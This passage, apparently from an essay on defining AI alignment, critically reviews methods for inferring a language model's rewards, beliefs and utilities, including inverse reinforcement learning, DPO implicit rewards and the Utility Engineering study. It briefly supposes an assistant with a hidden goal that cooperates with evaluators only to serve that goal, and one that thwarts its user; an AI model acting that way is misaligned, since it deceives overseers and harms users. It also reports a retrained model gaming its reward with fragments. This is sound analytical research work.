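- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else

Each needs only a program for π and a few extra lines. A reasonable account of a person would probably need far more, because it would have to quantify her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable account is more complex, citing as support that human irrationality is hard to define and that people disagree about what counts as irrational.

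Their argument about reversed goals does not depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R gives p(R), which is π again. The reversed pair therefore fits the same behaviour, and its description is only two minus signs longer. Describing an assistant as competently serving its user is thus about as simple as describing it as wanting to thwart her and always choosing the plan worst suited to doing so. The utility-match definition would call the assistant aligned under the first description and about as misaligned as possible under the second.

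The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language express operations such as negation briefly, which seems a mild condition. Counting running time as well as program length does not remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, but their proofs would apply equally to a neural network. People can judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Those assumptions presumably suit humans, but it is much less clear that they suit a language model, which can solve a hard mathematical problem and then make a mistake that no mathematician would make.

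### How wrong a model of choice can be

Practical IRL algorithms avoid the impossibility result by assuming a particular planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three most common assumptions about how the agent chooses actions. An optimal agent always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(V/T), where V is an action's expected value if the agent acts optimally afterwards and T measures how random its choices are. A maximal causal entropy agent trades off expected reward against the randomness of its actions.

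For each of these models, Skalse and Abate characterise exactly which reward functions remain possible once the policy is known. They also prove necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a real policy can depart from the model without making the inferred reward inaccurate. Their results apply to every algorithm that uses one of these models, so a better algorithm can't recover what the model leaves undetermined.

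A single choice shows both problems. Under the Boltzmann model,

V(a) − V(b) = T × log[π(a)/π(b)].

If the assistant books the safe flight 73 per cent of the time, the logarithm is about 1, so the difference in value is about T. The safe flight could be worth $10 more to the assistant with T at $10, or $1 more with T at $1. If the assistant isn't Boltzmann-rational, the formula still ranks the options correctly as long as the assistant picks the better one more often, but it may get the size of the difference wrong.

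When a policy chooses the worse option more often, the Boltzmann model even ranks the options in the wrong order, as it would for the penalty-trained policy described earlier. With T = 0.5, the Boltzmann model estimates the reward difference between that policy's two replies as 0.5 × log(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.1. An observer who knew the reference policy could correct for it and recover the true difference of 1. Anyone who applies IRL to a language model trained in this way could realistically make this mistake.

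Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. They also cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options an agent had can be catastrophic. This is a concern with language models, whose options include any text they could have written.

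### Assumptions about the planner and access to its internals

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward, combined with enough data, might determine the rest. In the flight example, assuming a competent planner rules out the third explanation, and the side bet then distinguishes the other two. The assumption may be reasonable, but the bookings can't confirm it, because a faulty planner would fit them equally well.

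Looking inside an agent can provide evidence that its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Her decision procedure could show which explanation is right. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half, whereas if she wants Bob to win, it estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

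This works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. In a neural network, researchers must first establish what the internal quantities represent, for instance with probes.

Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help when the planner is unknown. A planner that returns the policy π for every reward can do so in any number of environments, provided that π covers the agent's behaviour in all of them.

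### Recovering beliefs by supplying the goals

Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reverses the problem and infers a model of the environment from a policy and a set of goals. Its agents take a goal as an extra input, much as an assistant takes an instruction.

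Suppose the assistant will make ten bookings through Frankfurt, and an evaluator lets it choose between two ways to succeed. It can begin by sending an email and succeed if at most k of the ten connections hold, or begin by making a calendar entry and succeed if more than k hold. Its first action reveals which result it treats as more likely. An assistant that gives each connection a 0.7 chance of holding puts the probability that more than six hold at 65 per cent, and that more than seven hold at 38 per cent. As the evaluator raises k, this assistant switches from the calendar entry to the email at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. The pessimist, which gives each connection a 0.5 chance, switches at k = 5.

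The method works because the evaluator has fixed the utility function. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so the assistant's attitude to $60 and $100 has no effect on the choice. A competence requirement also limits how faulty the planner can be, which leaves the probabilities as the only unknown.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent must see the current state and act deterministically. For every goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An evaluator can then recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

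√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent only at goals one step ahead, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

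Language models usually sample their actions and rarely see the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for its first action would still achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet an observer could infer nothing from its choices. The extension also requires goals about the state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the state that produces its observations. An assistant judged only on the confirmation messages it receives would be an example of this exception.

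The theorem recovers the true environment because it defines competence as success in the real world. The pessimist does not meet that standard. At k = 5 it bets that at most five connections will hold, which happens 15 per cent of the time, when the other option would succeed 85 per cent of the time. To recover beliefs that may be false, Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model, including the pessimist's 0.5, but this version assumes that the model exists. Neither version shows that the agent uses a model to plan. The original theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains enough information to recover the environment.

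To apply the method to an assistant with unknown goals, an evaluator could recover its probabilities using supplied goals, then use those probabilities to interpret its ordinary bookings. A probability of 0.7 would count against pessimism as the explanation for the safe flight, but only if the assistant relies on the same probability when nobody has given it a goal. Caution could still explain the choice. Error would become less plausible if the assistant had handled the supplied goals well, though it might plan less carefully in ordinary use. An assistant with a goal of its own might also pursue the supplied goals competently because cooperating served that goal. The evaluator would then learn what the assistant believed about flights but not what it wanted.

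## Recovering a reward function from a language model's outputs

Researchers can get from a language model to a reward function in two ways. They can run IRL on the text the model writes, or they can calculate a reward from the probabilities it gives to that text. Language models are in one respect easier subjects than people or robots. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. Everything about the decision problem is known except the reward. (This stops being true once other software turns the tokens into flight bookings.)

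### Maximum-margin IRL

Maximum-margin IRL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describe the state s, and w is a list of weights. If μ(π) stands for the features that a policy π collects on average, the method looks for weights under which the observed policy π_E beats every alternative π by a fixed margin:

w · μ(π_E) ≥ w · μ(π) + 1.

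The margin of 1 is arbitrary, because doubling the weights doubles the margin. Nobody can list every alternative, so the algorithm starts with one, such as a random policy, and finds the weights that best separate the observed policy from it. It then uses those weights to generate a new alternative, adds it to the list and repeats until the observed policy's lead is negligible.

Suppose the travel assistant's trips arrive on time 95 per cent of the time and cost $400 on average. The only alternative on the list is to buy the cheapest ticket every time, which gives 70 per cent and $300. A weight of 8 on punctuality and −1 on each $100 spent satisfies the condition, since 8 × 0.25 − 1 = 1. But so does a weight of 0 on punctuality and +1 on each $100, which rewards spending money. Adding the option of always booking an airline that is often late and costs more than $400 would rule out the second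 pair of weights. The recovered reward therefore depends on the alternatives the analyst considers as well as on the features.

### Rewards recovered from detoxified models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied the method to two Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both tiny by current standards. They first used reinforcement learning to make the models write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. This gave them a known reward to compare with the recovered one.

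The inverse reinforcement learning step takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and treats the tuned model's reply as better than the untuned model's. A linear layer scores each reply from the untuned model's internal activations for that reply. Training pushes the better reply's score above the worse one's, with a steeper penalty when the order is wrong.

The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. The larger model's reward also separated the two groups more widely, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. According to an appendix, the smaller model's reward caught only half of the toxic test sentences while passing 99 per cent of the harmless ones, which implies an accuracy of about 75 per cent on a balanced test set. The training data came from a pool of 1,500 sentences already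 labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the paper does not make clear how many of them the tuned model wrote. If most came from elsewhere, the accuracy is mainly evidence of how well a linear layer can detect toxicity, and much weaker evidence of what the model's behaviour reveals.

In some runs the reinforcement learning failed, leaving the model's text about as toxic as before. The smaller model's recovered reward then did no better than chance. Joselowitz and colleagues sensibly suggest using IRL to diagnose failed training. But this result also means that the method measures the difference between two versions of a model. If the travel assistant overvalued expensive flights both before and after its last round of training, IRL on before-and-after pairs could miss this.

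Joselowitz and colleagues also looked for non-identifiability by saving a reward model after each of 60 passes through the training procedure. Eight of these models classified toxicity about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others gave harmless sentences large bonuses. Part of this variation may not matter, because adding a constant to every score can turn penalties into bonuses without changing how sentences compare. They present the variety as a strength, arguing that it reflects the variability of human preferences. That is hard to accept because a single classifier supplied the reward in training.

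### Bayesian audits

Several of the same researchers later replaced the single estimate with a probability distribution over reward functions. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, start from a prior that centres every weight on zero. They then assume that the tuned model prefers its own reply o⁺ to the untuned model's reply o⁻ with probability

P(o⁺ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α w · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])),

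where α is a fixed constant. Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior distribution over w, and a wide posterior means that many reward functions still fit.

The tests used models with up to 8 billion parameters. After detoxification training, the recovered reward ranked the tuned reply above the untuned one in 75 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77 per cent for one with 8 billion. When the training reward was a helpfulness score instead, both figures were about 73 per cent.

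Bou and colleagues fed in the pairs over five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. The posterior narrowed every time, which they take as evidence that non-identifiability was falling. However, this posterior captures uncertainty only about the weights. If the real reward is not linear in the chosen features, or the model's outputs do not follow the assumed formula, more data will narrow the posterior around a wrong answer. Five rounds also produced a much narrower posterior than a single round, with slightly lower accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior however the data are divided, so the extra certainty must come from additional data or from their approximation.

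The uncertainty estimates are still useful for deciding when not to trust the reward. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the resulting completions. The variance of the reward across the posterior scored about 0.87 on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard toxicity score did barely better than chance.

### Better predictions from a worse reward

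*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) reports results that suggest a recovered reward can predict preferences well without being close to the true one. Its method gives extra weight to "failures", which are pairs that the current reward estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The method can find failures from these narrow score margins alone or with the help of toxicity labels.

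One measure was how well each recovered reward separated preferred replies from the others. The other was the distance between its scores and the true reward's, after adjusting for shift and scale. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for exact opposites. The table gives results for Pythia-410M with versions of maximum-entropy IRL, which fits preference probabilities instead of a hard margin.

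| Method | Separation of replies (1 is perfect) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures, found from narrow margins | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best predictor is the furthest from the true reward. (According to the paper's text, the version without labels has the smallest distance, but the paper's own results contradict this.) One possible reason is the method's extra constraints. Patel and colleagues prove that these constraints shrink the set of reward functions that fit, but when two replies are almost equally good, requiring a wide margin between them can exclude the true reward from the set.

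All three papers measure success by how closely the recovered reward matches the training reward, which the model may not be pursuing. The CoinRun agent, for example, was trained with a reward for reaching the coin but often ran past it. An IRL method that returned the coin reward would score perfectly by this measure but misdescribe the agent's behaviour.

### The reward implied by a policy's probabilities

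The second route needs no sample of replies. It starts from the equation derived earlier for a policy that is optimal under a KL penalty, written here for a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) describe in *From r to Q* how direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this identity. DPO takes pairs of replies that people have compared and adjusts the policy until the first term is higher for the preferred reply, without first training a reward model. That term is called the implicit reward, and any language model has one once someone chooses β and π_ref.

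The choice of π_ref can decide which reply comes out on top. The earlier policy trained with β = 0.5 gave the better reply with probability 0.451 and the worse one with probability 0.549. Here is the implicit reward of the first reply minus that of the second, under four different references:

| Reference probabilities | Difference in implicit reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | +1.00 |
| 0.451 and 0.549 | 0 |
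| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | −0.79 |

Only the first row uses the reference from training. The third row is calculated as if the model had started out giving the two replies equal probability, and it has the same error as the Boltzmann model.

Any reward function r is consistent with a language model's policy π under a suitable choice of reference policy. If the reference policy is proportional to π(y) exp(−r(y)/β), then π is the optimal policy for r with a KL penalty of weight β. This closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, with the reference policy in place of the unknown planner.

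Even if the engineers who trained a model can look up its reference, the implicit reward still depends on the model's history. If two companies started from different models and arrived at identical weights, their assistants would behave identically in every situation but have different implicit rewards. This is odd if a utility function is supposed to explain what an agent will do. A model trained in several stages also has several possible references, and each gives a reward that reflects the change since a different stage.

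### Logits as Q-values

Rafailov and colleagues extend the idea from whole replies to single tokens. A Q-function Q(s, a) gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and continues optimally. In the "soft" version, which includes the KL penalty, the optimal policy is

π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / β), with V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β),

summed over all possible next tokens a. A language model computes its probabilities in the same way. It gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then exponentiates and rescales the scores. One can therefore treat the logits as Q-values and work backwards to a reward for each token. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward function.

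The claim that a reward function can always be recovered is less informative than it sounds. The argument uses only the form of the network's final calculation, so it applies equally to an untrained network with random weights. Like the utility function that one can construct for any policy, the recovered reward function redescribes behaviour.

The logits also contain an arbitrary constant. Logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 102 and 101. Adding 100 to every logit in one state raises the recovered reward of each token the model might write there by 100 and lowers the reward of the token that led there by 100. This is the reward shaping described earlier, and it means the reward for an individual token has no fixed value.

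According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), if ordinary pretraining uses text that consists of nearly optimal demonstrations, the model's logits are the optimal Q-function for a specific inverse reinforcement learning objective. The resulting "endogenous reward" is, up to shaping, the log-probability of each token. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the recovered reward is unique, but it gets this uniqueness by assuming a maximum-entropy planner and then choosing the reward with the smallest norm among those that fit. Nothing in the model's behaviour shows that this reward is the right one.

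For replies of equal length, using log-probability as the reward is equivalent to using a uniform reference, as in the third row of the table. The assumption that demonstrations nearly maximize a single reward is also doubtful, because internet text includes jokes, lies and mistakes. A system that optimizes its own log-probability one token at a time does best by always writing the most predictable token. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a "triviality bias" in rewards of this kind and proposes a correction that compares a specialist model with a generalist one. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) similarly derives token rewards from fine-tuning on demonstrations, but measures them relative to a baseline. Both methods again require researchers to choose a reference.

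### Why implicit rewards generalize poorly

Even with the correct reference model, an implicit reward can get simple preferences wrong. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add a linear layer that computes a score from the network's activations. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss function.

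In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to rank four replies that expressed agreement above four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model learned to rank these replies perfectly. When tested on paraphrases of the replies, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They almost always ranked the paraphrase that expressed disagreement higher.

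Razin and colleagues attribute this to how the two kinds of model learn. An explicit model scores the activations for the whole reply, which tend to be similar for replies that mean the same thing. An implicit reward can rise only if the reply's own tokens become more probable relative to the reference model. Raising the probability of one token can lower the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including synonyms. In a simplified case with one-token replies and fixed activations, they prove that an implicit reward stays at 50 per cent accuracy on tokens absent from the training replies, however long training continues.

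They found a more mixed pattern after training six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on general chat data:

| Test replies | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75% | 65% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |

Implicit rewards do better in the last row, so dependence on exact wording cannot be the full explanation, and the researchers say that other factors probably matter too. They ruled out some alternatives. For instance, removing the reference from the calculation did not close the gap.

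They also rejected the explanation that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good replies, which may be harder than recognizing them. They trained a model to judge whether a route through a graph visited every point once and returned to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99 per cent of test pairs, but the model never wrote a correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward measures the relative change in a reply's probability. With β = 0.5, a reply whose probability rises from one in a billion to about seven in a billion gains one point of reward, but the model will still almost never write it.

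Both results make it difficult to use an implicit reward as the utility function in a definition of alignment. Utilities are assigned to outcomes, so two messages that book the same flight should have the same utility, but an implicit reward is assigned to each string of tokens and can be much higher for one message than for the other. An analyst could add up the probabilities of all the messages that book each flight and compare the totals, but would still need a reference.

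### Retraining and the question of pursuit

A more demanding test of a recovered reward is to train another model on it. Joselowitz and colleagues tried this with the 70-million-parameter Pythia, which originally produced toxic text in response to 12.4 per cent of test prompts. Training on the original reward reduced this to 6.7 per cent, and training on the recovered reward reduced it to 6.2 per cent. The two rewards also gave matching results with the 410-million-parameter model, but the original reward had only reduced toxicity from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, so there was little effect to reproduce. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, a reward recovered with extra weight on failures reduced toxicity to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and 4 per cent for the true reward.

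Retraining can also expose faults that do not show up in the original sample. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from their first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. A reward that ranks existing replies fairly well can still fail under optimization, because optimization produces replies unlike any in the sample.

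A successful retraining run shows that the recovered reward contains enough information to produce similar behaviour in a second model, but not that the first model pursues that reward or even represents it. A tuned model that had merely stopped writing certain words would yield much the same reward as one that cared about not offending people. The later IRL experiments also treat each reply as a single choice with no further consequences, so they cannot show whether a model would act now to make the conversation less toxic later.

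To get evidence that a model pursues a reward, an evaluator would have to change what the model believes about how to get it, as Højmark and colleagues did with their documents about graders. Suppose IRL on the travel assistant's bookings returned a reward for punctuality, and the assistant had always booked the same punctual airline. The evaluator could tell it that the airline's crews were about to strike. An assistant that pursued punctuality should switch airlines, whereas one that merely had a habit of booking that airline might not. The IRL experiments on language models did not include such a test.

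## Fitting utility functions to a model's choices

Economists often learn what people value by offering them pairs of options. The same approach works with a language model, and it is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the replies the model happens to write. The result is a fitted utility, a utility function estimated from the model's choices with no claim that the network computes it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to 23 language models and concluded that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". If they are right, a fitted utility could supply the U that the utility-match definition needs.

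### From forced choices to numbers

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the main experiments used 8,965 of them. The first pairs were chosen at random, and an algorithm then favoured pairs with similar estimated utilities and outcomes that had appeared less often.

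They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome has no fixed utility. Every time the language model compares x with something else, the utility of x is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the direct flight to Oslo has a mean of 1, the Frankfurt ticket has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the assistant picks the direct flight Φ(1) = 84 per cent of the time. The fitting program adjusts all 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones.

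The gap between two means reflects how reliably the model picks one outcome over the other, not how much is at stake. Suppose the assistant always takes $11 over $10 and always takes $1 million over $10. Both frequencies are 100 per cent, so these choices alone do not show which gap is larger. The fit can estimate distances only from inconsistent choices. The same is true of the Boltzmann model, which also infers differences in value from choice frequencies.

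### How consistent the choices are

The researchers tested the fit by using it to predict choices on randomly selected pairs left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer. Mazeika and colleagues write that cycles fall below 1 per cent in the largest models, but the value they give for GPT-4o, a base-ten logarithm of −1.61, equals about 2.5 per cent.

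The version of the paper published at NeurIPS adds a useful comparison with random answers, but random answers are an easy standard to beat. An imaginary sorter could put the 500 outcomes into six equal classes, from terrible to excellent. It would always pick the outcome from the better class, and toss a coin when both came from the same class. Average confidence in the table is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair.

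| | Random answers | GPT-4o | Six-class sorter (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 93% |
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% | 92% |
| Cycles | 33% | 2.5% | under 1% |

(Three random majorities should form a cycle only a quarter of the time, so the paper's measure may also count some ties.)

The sorter has coherent preferences, and a utility function with six values represents them. It does about as well as GPT-4o on all three measures, although it can't rank a kayak against a coffee mug. GPT-4o surely makes finer distinctions than the sorter, but the figures don't establish how fine. The figures are strong evidence that GPT-4o's answers follow a broad ordering from bad to good, but much weaker evidence of the precise values that a definition of alignment needs when an agent faces a gamble.

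Larger models have more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping pretraining data. The models may therefore have learned a ranking that most people share. Fitting a utility function also does not establish whether it belongs to the model or to a character the model is playing. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump only 0.13.

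### Gambles, means and delays

An ordering of outcomes is enough to describe choices under certainty. To test whether the models behave like expected-utility maximizers, the researchers added lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as for any other outcome, and compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's prizes, here 0.5 × U($100) + 0.5 × U($0). The average difference between the two was smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with MMLU score was −0.87.

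This is among the paper's more impressive results, because the Thurstonian fit does not force the two numbers to agree. But it tests the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only indirectly. The fit infers the distances between utilities from inconsistency in the model's choices, so a perfectly consistent maximizer of expected utility could fail the test because its choices revealed only an order. A small average error can also hide a systematic violation of the axioms. A direct test of the independence axiom would offer a model pairs of choices like Allais's and count how often its preference reversed.

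A second set of lotteries had no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The mismatch between the two again shrank as capability increased, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.68. Any remaining mismatch could arise because the model's preferences are inconsistent or because the calculation uses probabilities that differ from the model's own.

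The researchers also asked whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. If promotion is worth 1 and the alternative, burning out and leaving, is worth 0, then working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the utilities fitted the pattern badly.

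They interpret this as evidence that models value some states for what they lead to. However, a model that simply approved of hard work would produce much the same result, because hard work usually leads to good outcomes and the realistic probabilities reflect that. The control with unrealistic probabilities can't separate the two explanations. A better test would be to persuade the model that hard work no longer leads to good outcomes and check whether its utility for hard work falls.

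Another result is in tension with the claim of growing coherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a delayed sum falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as it tends to in people. Suppose an agent values a payment after t months at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its face value. Then $1,050 in one month is worth about $955 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. But $1,050 in 13 months is worth slightly more than $1,000 in 12 months, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. If it still discounts from the present a year later, it will take the $1,000 instead. The researchers emphasize that hyperbolic discounting gives weight to the distant future. It also tends to make an agent's plans inconsistent over time, although the researchers did not observe a reversal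 because every choice in their experiment included an immediate payment.

### Utility probes and open questions

All the evidence so far comes from models' answers of "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the network by training linear probes to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the model's activations on a description of that outcome. The probes predicted choices little better than chance in the smallest models, but in the largest they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted to the answers. The researchers describe this result as direct evidence of utility representations.

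The probes show that the larger models contain information about the ranking in a simple form. But a model that predicts text well would need such information anyway. For example, the information that people regard asteroid impacts as bad helps in predicting how a news story about one continues. As with the probe that replaced a critic, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose. Changing the relevant activations and checking whether the choices changed would help settle this, but the researchers did not report doing so.

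The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option that their fitted utility function ranked highest just over 60 per cent of the time. That is probably far better than chance, since there are many paintings to choose from, but the function still predicts the wrong answer in nearly 40 per cent of cases. Like the forced choices, the open questions ask for a stated preference, so the answers are weak evidence of what a model does when nobody asks what it prefers.

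Mazeika and colleagues then tried to change a model's utilities. They prompted one model to play American citizens with profiles drawn from census data, six for each question, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes. On new pairs drawn from the same pool of outcomes, agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The share of open questions on which the model named its top-ranked option fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. One might expect a bigger fall if the model had kept its old answers to the open questions, so the retraining probably affected more than its A-or-B choices. It is hard to judge how much more without knowing how often the top-ranked option changed. The researchers contrast this method with training that modifies surface behaviour, but it also works by adjusting the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B".

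### Exchange rates between lives

In the paper's most widely discussed finding, the fitted utilities imply that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. The fitted utility of GPT-4o's own wellbeing is also higher than that of a middle-class American's wellbeing. The model's answers may include denials of such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

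To calculate these rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

U(N) = a × ln N + b.

Two quantities are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If both goods have the same slope a, this happens when

N₁ / N₂ = exp( [b₂ − b₁] / a ).

The slope a measures how strongly the model's choices depend on the number of lives. If ten times as many lives raises utility by 0.5, and the Japanese curve lies 0.5 above the American one, the exchange rate is ten to one. With the same gap between the curves, the rate would be about three to one if ten times as many lives raised utility by 1, and a hundred to one if it raised utility by 0.25. An extreme exchange rate can therefore mean that a model's choices depend strongly on nationality or only weakly on the number of lives.

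Forcing a choice may also create preferences that the model would not otherwise express. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model can answer that it is indifferent. In a Thurstonian fit, a model that is nearly indifferent between two lives but always breaks the tie the same way looks as decisive as one with a strong preference.

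Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. In an appendix that was already in their first version, they argue that models express indifference in forced choices by always picking the same letter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, and it improved the fit's predictions across many models. A bias towards one letter that matters only in close cases would produce the same pattern, but in either case averaging records the options as nearly equal.

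That answer does not cover a tie-break based on content, such as a slight but reliable lean towards one country. Offering unequal numbers of lives would test for this. If nationality only broke ties, GPT-4o should switch to the American option as soon as that option saved two lives instead of one, and the exchange rate would be well below two. A convincing replication would offer one Japanese life against five or nine American lives, with a neutral answer available. Even then, a model's neutral answers might reflect training to say that all lives are equal. If the two formats disagreed, a single utility function could not describe both. The forced choice would be the better guide to how a system would allocate scarce ambulances, while the neutral answer would be more relevant to a system that gives advice.

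The wording of the question may also affect the fit. The prompt presents the options as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. In the limitations section of the NeurIPS version, the researchers concede that this does not specify the starting point. A model that believed cancer already had a cure would assign little value to learning that it did. They say they found little distortion in practice, but give no figures. The same problem could affect the exchange rates, because news that ten people survived in one country may imply different background facts from the same news about another. The fit would then wrongly attribute a difference in the model's beliefs to its values.

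The two groups' findings appear to conflict on how stable models' answers are. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they got were highly correlated when they varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, or asked the question after a long software task. Khan and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

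Both can be right. A correlation over 500 very different outcomes depends mostly on easy comparisons, so the broad ranking could stay much the same under a change of wording that made the exchange rates meaningless. If rewording adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 to utilities with a standard deviation of 1, the utilities from two wordings still correlate at about 0.92. But if multiplying the number of lives by ten adds only 0.5 to the utility, an error of 0.3 in one curve changes an exchange rate by a factor of about four.

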